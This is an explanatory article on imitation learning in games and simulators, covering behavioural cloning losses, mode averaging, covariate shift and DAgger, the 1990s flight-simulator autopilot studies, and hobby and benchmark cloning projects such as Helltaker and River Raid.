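# Imitating human players in games: what a policy learned from recorded play recovers, and how it differs from what the player intended

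## How a program learns to play from recordings

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone using it. Games suit it well because the computer running a game can log every frame and key press, and anyone can test the result by letting the program play. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning, lets a program play by trial and error and adjusts it towards a higher numerical reward. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* that this method has produced superhuman players, but mostly one game at a time, because engineers have to build a training environment and write a reward for each game. Imitation requires no reward or trial and error. But it is less clear what the program learns, since it may pick up a player's habits without the competence behind them, and the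 log doesn't record what the player was trying to do.

### Observations, actions and the cloning objective

An observation is what the program receives at one moment, usually the pixels on the screen or the position of the pieces on a board. An action is what it sends back, such as a set of key presses, a mouse movement or a chess move. A policy is the rule that links observations to actions. Today it is usually a neural network that returns either a single action or a probability for each possible action. A demonstration is a recording of a person playing, stored as pairs of observation and action. Yue and colleagues, for example, recorded experienced players of 3D games at 20 frames per second and kept more than 8,300 hours, or about 600 million pairs of a screen image and the player's keyboard and mouse input. A single frame often lacks information that matters, so many policies also receive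 a sequence of earlier frames.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from such data. It turns play into a prediction problem: given the observation, predict the action that the player took. Dean Pomerleau used the idea in the late 1980s to train a neural network to steer a vehicle, and the core of the method has changed little since. For each recorded pair, the training program looks up the probability π(a | o) that the policy gave to the recorded action a after the observation o, and charges a penalty equal to minus its logarithm. It then adjusts the network to make the total small:

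L = −Σₜ ln π(aₜ | oₜ)

The loss is about 0.1 if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01, so it heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

This formula follows from a more ambitious aim. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) starts from the requirement that the policy should generate whole episodes (complete runs of the game) with the same probabilities as the human players. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, and is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The probability of an episode is a long product. Some of its factors belong to the game (how likely each new frame is, given what came before), and the others belong to the policy. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the game's terms drop out because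 adjusting the network cannot change them, which leaves the sum above. The method therefore works without any knowledge of the game's rules. But much of the trouble with cloning arises because the average is taken over situations that the human players reached, and the program never acts during training.

### Averages and probabilities

The logarithmic penalty, also called cross-entropy, suits actions that come from a finite list. For actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle, programmers often use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values instead. Lin's dissertation on styles of play, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines behavioural cloning with either loss. The two losses recover different things when players disagree.

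If a situation occurs many times in the recordings and m is the mean of the actions players took there, the average squared error of a prediction c is (c − m)² plus the variance of those actions. The variance does not depend on c, so the best prediction is m. When the actions come from a list, players choose action i in a share pᵢ of cases and the policy gives it probability qᵢ. The average cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, is the entropy of p, which depends only on the players, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is zero only when q equals p. With enough data and a flexible enough network, squared error therefore recovers the mean action, and cross-entropy recovers how often players chose each action.

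In a set of recordings, players run towards a pillar in the middle of a corridor. Half pass it on the left, which the log stores as a steering value of −1, and half pass it on the right, stored as +1. A policy that always steers left is right for half the recordings and off by 2 for the rest, so its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A policy that steers straight ahead is off by 1 every time, so its average squared error is 1. Training by squared error therefore favours hitting the pillar over either route the players took. Cross-entropy, with left, right and straight ahead as the options, is lowest when the policy gives left and right a probability of one half each and straight ahead a probability of zero.

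Recordings like these, in which players respond to the same situation in several distinct and sensible ways, are called multimodal demonstrations. Predicting a compromise that no player would choose is called mode averaging. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports a case almost identical to the pillar example, in which a robot had to push a block past an obstacle. Half of the 100 training demonstrations went left and half went right, and a policy trained to minimize squared error pushed the block forward. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, built four navigation tasks, each with several valid routes. A policy that could return only one answer per observation followed the invalid average path and never succeeded at any of the tasks.

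Even a policy that has learned the probabilities draws a fresh action 20 times a second, so it could start left and continue right. Often the game prevents this, because a few steps to the left change the view, and the players who saw that new view mostly kept going left. Where the view does not show which choice the policy has already made, the policy can dither. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, compared both kinds of policy on obstacle courses, using a planning algorithm as the demonstrator. A policy trained by plain cloning with squared error collided in 56% of test cases with familiar numbers of obstacles and in 80% on new maps. Two methods that model several possible actions collided about as often, in 55 to 81% of trials, and changed heading abruptly far more often. Averaging in the first case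 and dithering in the second would explain these patterns, though the researchers note that they have not proved this for each collision.

How much this matters depends on how often the recorded players respond differently to the same situation. They may do so because their styles differ, because two choices are equally good, or because something outside the observation affected the choice. Datres and colleagues estimated between 1.0 and about 1.2 distinct responses per situation in several standard simulated robot benchmarks, where plain regression performed competitively. Counter-Strike players respond differently often enough that remedies are needed, which a later section covers.

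### When the policy's own actions decide what it sees

The most common check on a cloned policy is an offline metric, which scores how well the policy predicts recorded actions that were not used in training. Closed-loop play is a harder test, because the policy acts in the game and its own actions determine what it sees next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, distinguishes fitting errors and the averaging of strategies from a problem that only closed-loop play exposes, in which the policy drifts into situations that the recordings do not cover. This gap between the recorded situations and those the policy reaches by itself is called covariate shift.

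Suppose a policy errs once in 1,000 decisions and its errors are independent. It would score 99.9% on an offline metric. At 20 decisions per second, one minute of play takes 1,200 decisions, and the chance of getting through them without an error is 0.999 to the power 1,200, or about 30%. For ten minutes, the chance is about six in a million. This calculation is a simplification. Many errors do no harm, such as releasing a key one frame late, but a harmful error makes the next one more likely. When a kart slides to the edge of the track, the policy sees a view that a good driver never produced, and its training did not determine what it should do there.

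Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classical bound on the damage. Let an episode have T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's error rate in situations from the player's own recordings. Writing J for the expected total cost,

J(policy) ≤ J(player) + T²ε

The formula contains the square of T because about Tε errors are expected over the episode, and each can spoil up to T later decisions. In the one-minute example, if each error affected only the decision where it occurred, the policy would lose 1.2 decisions out of 1,200 on average. If the first error spoiled every later decision, the expected loss would be about 500. The formula gives 1,440, more decisions than the episode contains, so it guarantees nothing at that length and error rate. It is still tight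 in the mathematical sense, because in some constructed problems the extra loss does grow with the square of the length.

The same work shows this mechanism in two games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human steered around a track that floats in space, and a simple linear policy learned to map the image to the joystick position. Training on more of the human's laps did not make the policy fall off less often, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The policy trained on its play often got Mario stuck against obstacles, because the recordings contained no examples of jumping from that position.

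Ross and colleagues responded with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. The policy then plays while the program records the situations that arise, and the human labels each one with the action he or she would have taken. The program adds these pairs to the earlier ones, retrains the policy on the full set, and repeats the cycle. In Super Tux Kart, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 pairs. After five rounds the policy hardly ever fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did.

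The accompanying guarantee replaces one factor of T by a number u, the most that a single wrong action can worsen the result if the human takes over straight afterwards. The policy's total shortfall against the human is then about uTε, with ε now measured on situations that the learning policies visited. Where a player can recover within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. Where one blunder can lose the whole game, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger is also harder for the human, who has to judge situations that the learning policy got into. Yue and colleagues used a lighter version in which an annotator watched the policy play, took the controls when it got stuck, and handed them back once it was free. Training used only the human's actions from these sessions, which made up less than 1% of the data.

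### How later theory qualifies the square

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that part of the quadratic bound comes from how the older analysis measures the fit. For more than a decade, researchers had commonly taken that bound to mean that learning from recordings alone is fundamentally worse than learning with a human available during training. The older analysis bounds the chance of an error at a typical decision, multiplies by T to cover an error anywhere in the episode, and multiplies by T again for the damage. Training on the logarithmic penalty directly controls the probability that the policy and the player differ at any point in an episode, which removes one factor of T. For a given quality of play, the number of recorded episodes required then grows in proportion to T instead of T², and no interactive method can improve on that in every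 case.

The result holds only if the player responds to each situation in one fixed way, the network can represent the player's policy exactly, and the same network parameters are used at every step. Practical systems nearly always meet the last condition, but people do not meet the first because they vary their responses. For such players, Foster and colleagues prove that the requirement goes back to T² in the worst case, and that having a human available to consult does not change this in general. Their experiments confirm the theory where its conditions hold. In the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not widen the gap between the policy and its demonstrator. But the demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as the learner, so the learner could represent its policy exactly.

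A policy can probably never copy a human player exactly, because it sees and remembers less than the person did. This is called misspecification, and it may be the larger problem. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the losses of cloning grew strongly with episode length and those of DAgger more weakly, and its authors suspect misspecification more than a shortage of data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that there is a limit to how much any efficient change to the training algorithm can correct for misspecification. Loss that grows with the square of episode length is therefore still a risk for mismatched policies, but it is no longer considered a general law of cloning.

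Continuous actions are a separate difficulty. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent and the system damps small disturbances on its own. The logarithmic result requires the policy to match the demonstrator's exact action nearly every time, which is feasible for "left" or "right" but not for a steering angle with many decimal places. The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly and either without randomness or with the same amount of noise everywhere. Policies that generate actions in more elaborate ways can avoid the exponential growth, as can plain cloning when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. By this reasoning, chess moves and key presses should be easier to clone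 reliably than mouse aim.

### What a recording leaves out

All these results take the pairs of observation and action as given. The pairs record little of what went on in the player's mind. Lin describes a style of play as a projection of beliefs, values and intentions, and the log records only the projection.

Recordings of play don't include the player's goal. Yue and colleagues wanted a policy that follows written instructions, so they had a commercial vision-language model watch the recordings afterwards and propose instructions the player might have been following, such as moving towards a particular gate. They point out that this task has no unique answer. The same ambiguity arose between two people in an episode from the Interactive Agents Group. One player, looking at a red toy aeroplane, asked the other to lift the object next to the magenta table. The other lifted a blue keyboard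 that was also near the table. The episode counted as a success, and nothing in the second player's movements shows that the first probably meant the aeroplane.

Recordings also omit the player's plan. In the obstacle courses of Peng and colleagues, the planner had the whole map and had chosen one route to the exit, while the policy that learned from it received only a three-metre square around the robot. The demonstrations did not label the route, so the researchers had to infer the next passage from where the robot went over the following eight steps. A person who knows a level by heart has the same advantage over a policy that receives only the screen. Players also act on what they remember. If a player turns to face a doorway because an opponent went through it ten seconds earlier, a policy that receives only the last second of play has no information about why the player turned.

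The log also stores every pixel of a frame without marking where the player was looking. The policy has to learn which pixels mattered, and it can come to rely on ones that merely accompany the action, an error known as causal confusion. Reaction time also misaligns frames and actions. In a recording made at 20 frames per second, a player who needs a fifth of a second to respond presses the key four frames after the one that prompted it, but the log pairs the key press with the frame then on the screen. A policy can learn this delay if it has access to past frames, but learns the wrong pairing if it sees only the current one.

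### Actions, skill and goal

One might hope to recover three different things from recorded play. The most modest is the player's actions in familiar situations, which cloning aims to reproduce and an offline metric measures. This includes the player's weaknesses, because the objective doesn't favour good moves over bad ones. That is an advantage if the program is meant to play like a particular person or a typical amateur.

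The training objective does not require skill to carry over to new situations, and only closed-loop play can test whether it does. Yue and colleagues found that their policy did well on training metrics but poorly in live games, partly because the training code and the live code shrank the screen image with different functions. The resulting images looked the same to the eye, yet using the same function in both reduced the gap between training and live performance. This suggests how closely a cloned skill can be tied to the form of its recordings.

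The player's goal is harder still to recover, and a program can succeed at the other two without recovering it. Someone who knows that the point is to get past an obstacle will back up and try again when stuck against it. The cloned Mario had learned when to jump, which did not help once it had missed the moment. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour, but it has to use the same recordings. In Super Tux Kart, a driver who wants to win and one who only wants to stay on the track could both be expected to drive clean laps. They would act differently at a risky shortcut, but if the recorded laps never pass one, adding more of them will not show which goal the driver had.

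## A flight simulator in 1992: cloning pilots one at a time

In *Learning to Fly*, an early experiment on copying players, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) recorded people flying a simulated aircraft. The researchers had written the flight plan, so they knew what the players were trying to do. They had a program derive rules from the logs, then used the rules as an autopilot in the same simulator.

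The researchers worked from recordings because people often cannot explain a skill they perform without thinking. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes students who learned a simpler task, balancing a pole on a simulated cart. Two who had succeeded spent about a week trying to write their method as a program, but none of their versions could complete the task. One of them later ran a learning program on recordings of his own play and obtained several controllers that worked.

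### Three pilots and one flight plan

*Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes the flying experiment. Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, and flew on until they were 32,000 feet from the start. They then turned right to a compass heading of about 330 degrees, turned left at a distance of 42,000 feet to head back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed.

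The simulator wrote a record each time the pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or the flaps (wing surfaces that add lift at low speed). A flight produced up to 1,000 records, and the full set had about 90,000. Each record held the control settings and 15 readings of the aircraft's state, such as its angles, speed, altitude and position. The pilots also used cues that were missing from the log. For instance, they began the left turn when they reached the last grid line on the ground, which appeared in the log only as a distance.

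The simulator stored recent states and paired each action with the state from a fixed time earlier, to allow for the pilot's reaction time. That time is at least a second for something sudden. The fixed delay was an approximation, because pilots often anticipate where the aircraft will be and prepare a response. The finished autopilot delayed its actions by the same amount, a precaution that also matters in faster video games. It then averaged its recent outputs so that the stick could not jump instantly.

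The learning program, C4.5, builds decision trees, which are nested if-then tests that end in an action. It built 28 trees for each pilot, one for each of the four controls in each of the seven stages of the flight. The controls were the elevator (which tilts the nose up or down), the rollers (which bank the wings), thrust and flaps. Hand-written code tracked the stage and switched between the trees, so the autopilot didn't have to learn when to move from one stage to the next.

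One pilot's elevator tree for take-off was short. If the aircraft was moving and its nose was no more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the autopilot pulled the stick back firmly. Above 4 degrees, it returned the elevator to level. Because of the delay, the nose usually ended up at 11 degrees, close to the angle the pilot usually reached. The rule doesn't include the angle the pilot wanted, only the angle at which to stop pulling, so with a different delay or a more responsive aircraft it would produce a different climb.

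### Why each pilot had a separate autopilot

Sammut and his colleagues built a separate autopilot for each pilot because people flew the same plan in different ways. To hold altitude, for example, a pilot can adjust the throttle, since a faster aircraft has more lift, or use the elevator to keep tilting the nose slightly up and down.

Mixing the two styles could have produced a style that nobody used. Suppose two pilots are slightly too low. One adds thrust and leaves the stick alone, while the other pulls the stick back and leaves the thrust alone. C4.5 learned a separate tree for each control, so with pooled data the thrust tree might have copied the first pilot and the elevator tree the second. The autopilot would then have made both corrections and climbed too steeply. If each tree had copied the other pilot instead, the autopilot would have made neither correction. This resembles the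 mode averaging in the pillar example, except that here each control on its own does something a real pilot did.

Separate models avoid this problem, but each has less data to learn from, and they don't remove variation within one pilot's flying. Later researchers sometimes pooled players' data, which can help in chess because a majority vote can outplay the individual voters. Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, trained neural networks on pooled flights by 25 amateurs. They scored every flight against a geometric description of the manoeuvre and tried removing the worst ones. For a half loop followed by a half roll, training on the best 75% worked better than training on everything, but keeping only the best 60% made the results worse again. They tested each model only five times, too few to establish the exact cut-off.

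### Where the autopilots failed

The 1992 autopilots could fly the whole plan, including the landing. The researchers chose the trees partly by testing them in flight, in a closed loop. They pruned each tree progressively harder, cutting away branches that rested on little evidence, until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft. They then kept the smallest version that still worked.

The test still used a familiar route in calm air. Sammut reports that the autopilots could not cope with much variation in the starting conditions or with disturbances during the flight. Clones of people operating a simulated container crane had the same weakness.

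Good flying in calm air produces few examples of recovery. Once the aircraft is level at the right height and heading, the pilot has nothing more to do, and the simulator logged little during these periods because it wrote a record only when a control changed. In 1994 Arentz, a student at the same university, addressed this by adding random disturbances such as turbulence while people flew. The pilots then had to correct their course repeatedly, and the rules learned from these flights worked better under changed conditions. The underlying problem was covariate shift, for which DAgger offered a general method sixteen years later.

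### The clean-up effect

The autopilots also flew smoothly, and in some ways better than the people they copied. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had noticed the same thing in pole balancing in 1990 and called it the clean-up effect. Sammut attributes it to pruning. The slips, moments of inattention and subsequent corrections in a pilot's log are irregular, so they produce small branches in the tree, which pruning removes.

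Suppose 100 records describe nearly the same situation. In 80 of them the pilot holds the rollers still, and in the other 20 the pilot accidentally nudges them left or right. A pruned tree holds them still every time. Averaging has a similar effect when a program predicts a number. If each recorded action is the intended one plus a random slip with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent records misses the intended action by about σ/√n. With 100 records, the typical error falls to a tenth of the pilot's.

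This argument assumes that the pilot intended one action and that the slips cancel out. The same averaging steered a policy into the pillar because the differences between those records were choices rather than mistakes. Bad habits don't cancel out either, so the clone of a pilot who always starts a turn late will also start it late, though smoothly. In the 1992 experiment, averaging the autopilot's outputs would have smoothed its flight even without pruning, so pruning may not fully explain the smoothness.

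We can only tell whether a clone has come closer to the pilot's intention if we know what the pilot intended. *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (Camacho and Brazdil, 2001) used flights with known targets in a simulator of an F-16 fighter. One of the researchers flew 90 level left turns, each with a randomly chosen target altitude and bank angle, and half of the flights served as training data. Unlike the 1992 autopilots, these clones received the deviation from the target altitude as an input. The table gives the average deviation from the target on the other half of the turns, for the pilot and for clones built with two tree-learning programs.

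| | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Clone built with CART | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |
| Clone built with C4.5 | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |

The CART clone, whose trees predict numbers, stayed closer to all three targets than the pilot did, which is good evidence that it had filtered out mistakes. The C4.5 clone had the steadiest climb rate but strayed about 60% further from the target altitude than the pilot did. The pilot may have done some of his climbing and descending to get back to the right height, and the clone may have made too few of these corrections. A smoother flight is therefore weak evidence of a better copy unless someone also checks whether it met the goal.

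Bratko's pole-balancing study shows more clearly how pruning can remove something the player intended. The task was to bring the cart to the middle of its track without letting the pole fall. Bratko converted the recordings into simple qualitative features, such as whether the pole was leaning left or right, and pruned severely to get a readable tree. The tree described how the operator kept the pole swinging about the upright position, but it did not mention the cart's position or speed, because their influence on the operator's actions was too irregular to survive pruning. It also left open exactly when the operator reversed the push, and Bratko found in the simulator that small changes in this timing move the cart along the track. The operator may have been steering towards the middle in this way, but a pruning program can't distinguish a deliberate but irregular adjustment from a slip.

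A clone can also be less smooth than the operator it copies. Another of Bratko's clones balanced the pole well but reversed the force about five times as often as the human had. Bratko concluded that it used a different method from the operator's, closer to that of a textbook controller.

### Learning what the pilot was aiming for

A pilot who is too low wants to climb, and may use either the throttle or the elevator to do it. A rule that maps the situation directly to an action does not represent the aim separately from the means. If the usual means stops working, the rule does not show what an alternative should achieve.

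In a 1995 thesis, Stirling separated the two by asking an expert to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affected each quantity. A program then worked out which control to use for which goal, even if some of the controls failed. The goals had to be far more exact than those the pilots received. For the left turn, the pilots had only a starting point and a range of final headings, while Stirling's controller needed a bank of 25 degrees, give or take 2, and target ranges for pitch, airspeed and climb rate. The controller flew more smoothly and robustly than the clones, but much of its knowledge came from the expert rather than the recordings.

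*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), which goes back to a meeting in Oxford in July 1995, describes GRAIL, a method for learning separate rules for goals and effects from recorded flights. A goal rule predicts the value the pilot is aiming for in a given situation, and an effect rule predicts how a control setting changes the aircraft's motion.

One of their goal rules gives the target angle of the nose during take-off, in the log's units of a tenth of a degree. The target is 0 at the start of the run and rises to 100, or 10 degrees, once the aircraft is about 68 feet up. It drops to 40 above 1,919 feet and to 20 just below 2,000 feet, where the pilot had to level out. If the nose is at 97 and the target is 100, the controller calculates the difference of 3 and selects an effect rule that raises the nose at that rate, which sets the elevator to −0.28. This version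 contains the angle the pilot was trying to reach, while the 1992 tree recorded only when to stop pulling.

Bain and Sammut compared the length of the resulting programs in lines of code. For the take-off, GRAIL needed 65 lines and one recorded flight, compared with 221 lines and 30 flights for the older method. For the landing, it needed 680 lines and five flights, compared with 8,542 lines and 30 flights. The difference in training data was smaller than the difference in flights, because GRAIL sampled the aircraft about five times a second, while the older method stored only changes to the controls. For the take-off, GRAIL used 1,014 examples and the older method used 1,804.

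The new controllers were easier to read, but they did not fly better. GRAIL made a reasonable approach to the runway but had not yet matched the older autopilot at landing, and Bain and Sammut wrote that its robustness still needed to be shown. Its goals were also shallow, since the take-off rule links a height to a nose angle without recording why the pilot wanted that angle, and its thresholds are specific to one runway and one flight plan.

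Landing was also the part that people found hardest to put into words. In Shiraz's system for the same simulator, a trainer watched the autopilot and, when it went wrong, either added a rule or took over the controls. Trainers could write rules for most of the flight, but in the difficult parts some found it easier to take over and demonstrate.

### Turbulence and unfamiliar routes

Isaac and Sammut (2003) later found evidence that separate goals improve robustness. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, clones that learned goal settings and control skills separately flew manoeuvres in turbulence and could reuse them on a route that included new ones. The clones performed better when Isaac and Sammut corrected for the pilots' reaction time and their habit of acting before they reached a goal.

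Šuc, Bratko and Sammut (2004), in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, report a more detailed test on a simulated training aircraft. Pilots flew a circuit through eight square windows in the sky, each 200 feet wide, and then landed. From the recordings, the researchers learned a model of how the aircraft responds to its controls and a description of the path that the pilots tried to follow. At each moment the controller chose the action A whose predicted result was closest to the desired path:

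A* = argmin over A of difference(model(state, A), desired path)

According to the learned description of steering, the further the next window lay to one side, the more the pilot banked towards it, and the higher it lay, the more the pilot raised the nose. The recordings determined only the direction of these relationships, so the researchers generated 50 numerical versions at random. Of these, 27 completed the circuit fully or partly. Partial completion meant flying through at least five windows, missing the others by less than 100 feet, and landing.

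They then changed the conditions for ten clones that had flown the original circuit perfectly. All ten completed at least part of the circuit in turbulence, although the recorded flights contained none. Eight completed at least part of a new route with a climbing right turn, a manoeuvre absent from the recordings. These results are much better than the brittle flights of 1992, though the aircraft and task were different and the ten clones had already been selected for their perfect flights.

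The windows contributed much to this, because the controller always received the direction of the next one and so had to learn only how pilots fly towards a goal, not which goal they had. A human expert also chose which quantities the desired path should describe. The learned rule for airspeed depended on the aircraft's position relative to the runway instead of the next window, so in airspeed the clones remained tied to the original flight plan.

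## Small projects: Helltaker, River Raid and a twelve-game benchmark

Cloning no longer requires a research simulator. *I Trained a Neural Network to Play Helltaker* describes how a hobbyist used a 2013 laptop to clone their own play of a commercial game. In Helltaker, the player solves puzzles in Hell to win over demons, and nearly all of the game is turn-based. The author chose it because it has few possible states, its graphics are flat and static, and the screen always shows everything the player needs, which meant the network could work without memory.

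The author wrote a program to log key presses and record video, then played each level four times. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, learned to map each 64-by-64-pixel frame to a key. Another program then took screenshots of the running game, passed them to the network and pressed the keys it returned. At one time or another, the network completed most, possibly all, of the puzzles and dialogues, but it never survived the real-time part of Level IX.

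A reader asked whether the network had learned a general method or just the way through each level. The author replied, "It memorized them." Memorization is enough for a puzzle that always starts in the same position, provided the policy never leaves the recorded path. The author thought that two or three times as many recordings would fix the remaining mistakes in the puzzles, but did not test this. More recordings of the same levels would be unlikely to teach the network a method that works on others.

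### The waiting problem

A player usually thinks before moving, while the recorder keeps running. If it stores 10 frames a second and the player thinks for three seconds before pressing "up", the log holds 30 identical pictures, 29 with no key press and one with "up". A network that returns the most probable action will do nothing, which is the right prediction for 97% of these frames. But in a turn-based game the picture doesn't change until the player moves, so a network without memory will never move.

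The training loss is only part of the cause. With cross-entropy, the network would learn to give "up" a probability of 1 in 30. If the program drew its actions at random from the learned probabilities, it would press the key after 30 frames on average, as the player did. The hobbyist used a simpler fix, banning waiting so that the program always pressed the most probable key. This did no harm in the puzzles. In Level IX, however, the player sometimes has to stand still, and the program frequently ran down into the spikes at the bottom of the screen and died. The hobbyist suggested making the program take its second most probable action after a long wait, but didn't try it.

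In the puzzles, the player paused to think, and the pauses had no effect on the game. In Level IX, waiting was the right move. The log records both the pauses and the waiting as no key press.

Bigger projects have the same problem. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), a Minecraft project that a later section covers, found that people did nothing in 35% of frames, while early clones often did nothing in more than 95%. Every method it tried for deleting idle frames from the training data made the clone better at crafting items, and deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than deleting every idle frame. *CrafterDojo* (2025), which uses the small survival game Crafter, instead deleted idle runs shorter than 20 steps, along with everything recorded while the character slept. It kept the longer runs because some were deliberate, such as waiting beside a stone that blocks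 a skeleton's arrows. This raised the score from 95.5 to 97.7. The length of a pause therefore doesn't indicate its purpose in the same way across games, and someone who knows the game has to choose the cut-off.

Idle actions can also return after researchers delete all of them from the training data. VPT first predicted each key separately. Suppose half the players press "forward" and "attack" together, and the other half press "left" and "drop". Each of the four keys then has a predicted probability of one half, so the policy presses none of them 1 time in 16, although no player did that. It presses one of the players' two combinations only 2 times in 16. The separate trees for thrust and elevator in the flight simulator carried the same risk. When VPT predicted most keys jointly, the clone chose far fewer idle actions.

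Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the cause more directly by recording a person guiding a robot arm to put a ball in a basket. The recordings typically began with about three seconds before the operator moved. One type of policy, which generates whole sequences of actions, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the idle opening from the same recordings, policies trained in the same way failed to start in only 15 of 150 trials. A change in the equipment was not the reason, because a new policy trained on the uncut recordings failed to start in 9 of 10 trials during the later test period. Two other types of policy trained on the uncut recordings started in every trial. Idle frames therefore make freezing more likely, but the type of policy also matters.

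### Keys and video out of step

The Helltaker recordings had a second fault. The key log followed the computer's clock, but the screen recorder could take up to a sixth of a second longer to start, and the delay varied. A program that lined up the starts of the two files would pair each key press with a picture from up to a sixth of a second later. By then the character may already have moved, and the network would learn to press "up" in the square above the correct one.

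The author corrected this by hand for every recording, comparing the key log with the video frame by frame. Small errors remained, and the author believes they contributed to the failure in Level IX. The laptop was also too slow to run the network and the recording software together, but the network still failed with the recording software off.

Better recording software removes most of this problem. *From Pixels to States* (2026) adapted OBS Studio, a widely used screen recorder, to log the system time of each frame. The game timestamped its records using the same clock, so a program could match frames to records automatically.

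### River Raid: two ways to compare a clone with its player

Finishing a level is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether a clone plays like a particular person. *Behaviourally Cloning River Raid Agents* (Diels and Kazmi, 2020) examines this question in River Raid, a 1982 Atari game in which an aircraft flies up a river, shoots enemies and collects fuel. Diels and Kazmi cloned three players: a program that chose at random among the 18 possible actions, a program trained by reinforcement learning and then held fixed, and Diels. The clones received a short stack of recent frames, which gave them a little memory.

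One test compared how often the player and the clone chose each action. The researchers took 115 situations from a game that Diels had played, drew 100 actions from a program and 100 from its clone in each, and added up the differences between the two sets of frequencies:

d = Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) is the share of cases in which the player chose action a, and q(a) is the clone's share. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 2 if the two never choose the same action. Diels and Kazmi averaged it over the 115 situations, and also calculated it once for all actions pooled together. The pooled version is more lenient, because a clone that steers left and right as often as the player, but in the wrong places, has a small pooled distance but a large average distance.

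The other test compared complete games rather than individual actions. The researchers plotted each game as a point, by survival time and score, and used a statistical test to check whether the player's points and the clone's points could have come from the same distribution. The test gives a p-value, which is close to 0 when the two sets clearly differ.

The tests gave conflicting results for the clones of the trained program. Going from one recorded game to 250 reduced the average distance per situation from 1.10 to 0.45, and further recordings helped little. The whole-game results showed no such trend. A clone trained on 10 games had a distance of 0.72 but the best p-value of any clone, 0.27. A clone trained on 2,000 games chose its actions more accurately, with a distance of 0.45, but its p-value was 0.016, below the usual threshold for counting it as different from the original. Both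 looked similar to the original when the researchers watched them play. The researchers concluded that a good whole-game result is evidence of a good clone, but that a bad result is not strong evidence of a bad one.

The clone of the random program matched its actions poorly, with a distance of 1.05. Part of that is chance, since two samples of 100 actions from identical random players would differ by about 0.47. The rest is real error, because the network had learned preferences that the program did not have. The clone's complete games still resembled the program's fairly well (p = 0.06). A random player's left and right moves mostly cancel out, so it flies roughly straight, and a clone with slightly wrong frequencies can end up in much the same place.

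Conversely, a clone may choose the right action in nearly every test situation but miss the one dodge that keeps the aircraft alive. Its games would then be short, and covariate shift makes this worse.

The clone of Diels failed both tests. A person can't give 100 fresh responses to the same frame, so only the pooled comparison of actions was possible, and the clone's distance of 0.52 was the worst of the three players. For complete games, the p-value was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Diels and Kazmi suspected a shortage of data, among other causes, but quantity alone probably does not explain the failure, because the human clone learned from about 424,000 frames, roughly twice as many as in the trained program's 250 games.

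Diels's average score more than doubled while he was recording, so the recordings mix a beginner's habits with those of a better player, and the network had no information about which stage a frame came from. His play also varied more from game to game than that of the two programs. One second into each game, his screen differed from his most typical screen by 757 pixels on average, compared with 595 for the random program and 520 for the trained one. The researchers take this as a sign that people are harder to clone than programs, but one person who was still learning is weak evidence about people in general.

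### Twelve games and one recipe

Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, tested how well cloning works without game-specific engineering. They used five Atari games, the 1993 shooter Doom, and six games released after 2010, which ranged from a driving simulator to a dungeon crawler. The Atari data came from public collections with hundreds of recorded games for each title. Three people played Doom for a total of about an hour in one scenario and 45 minutes in another. For each of the six newer games, two people recorded 30 minutes each, which gave about 72,000 frames per game.

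The network was small even for 2020, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 512 units. It received one frame at a time, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels for Atari and at most 165 by 96 for the modern games. Kanervisto and colleagues left out earlier frames because they can give a network misleading cues. For games with several buttons, the network predicted each one separately. The program drew actions from the learned probabilities, which worked better than always taking the most probable one.

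They put the scores on a common scale, on which random key presses earn 0% and the human players 100%:

share of human score = (clone − random) / (human − random)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the scores they report.

| Game | Random | Human | Clone | Share of human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 173 | 12,903 | 812 | 5% |
| Video Pinball | 22,622 | 34,880 | 21,715 | −7% |
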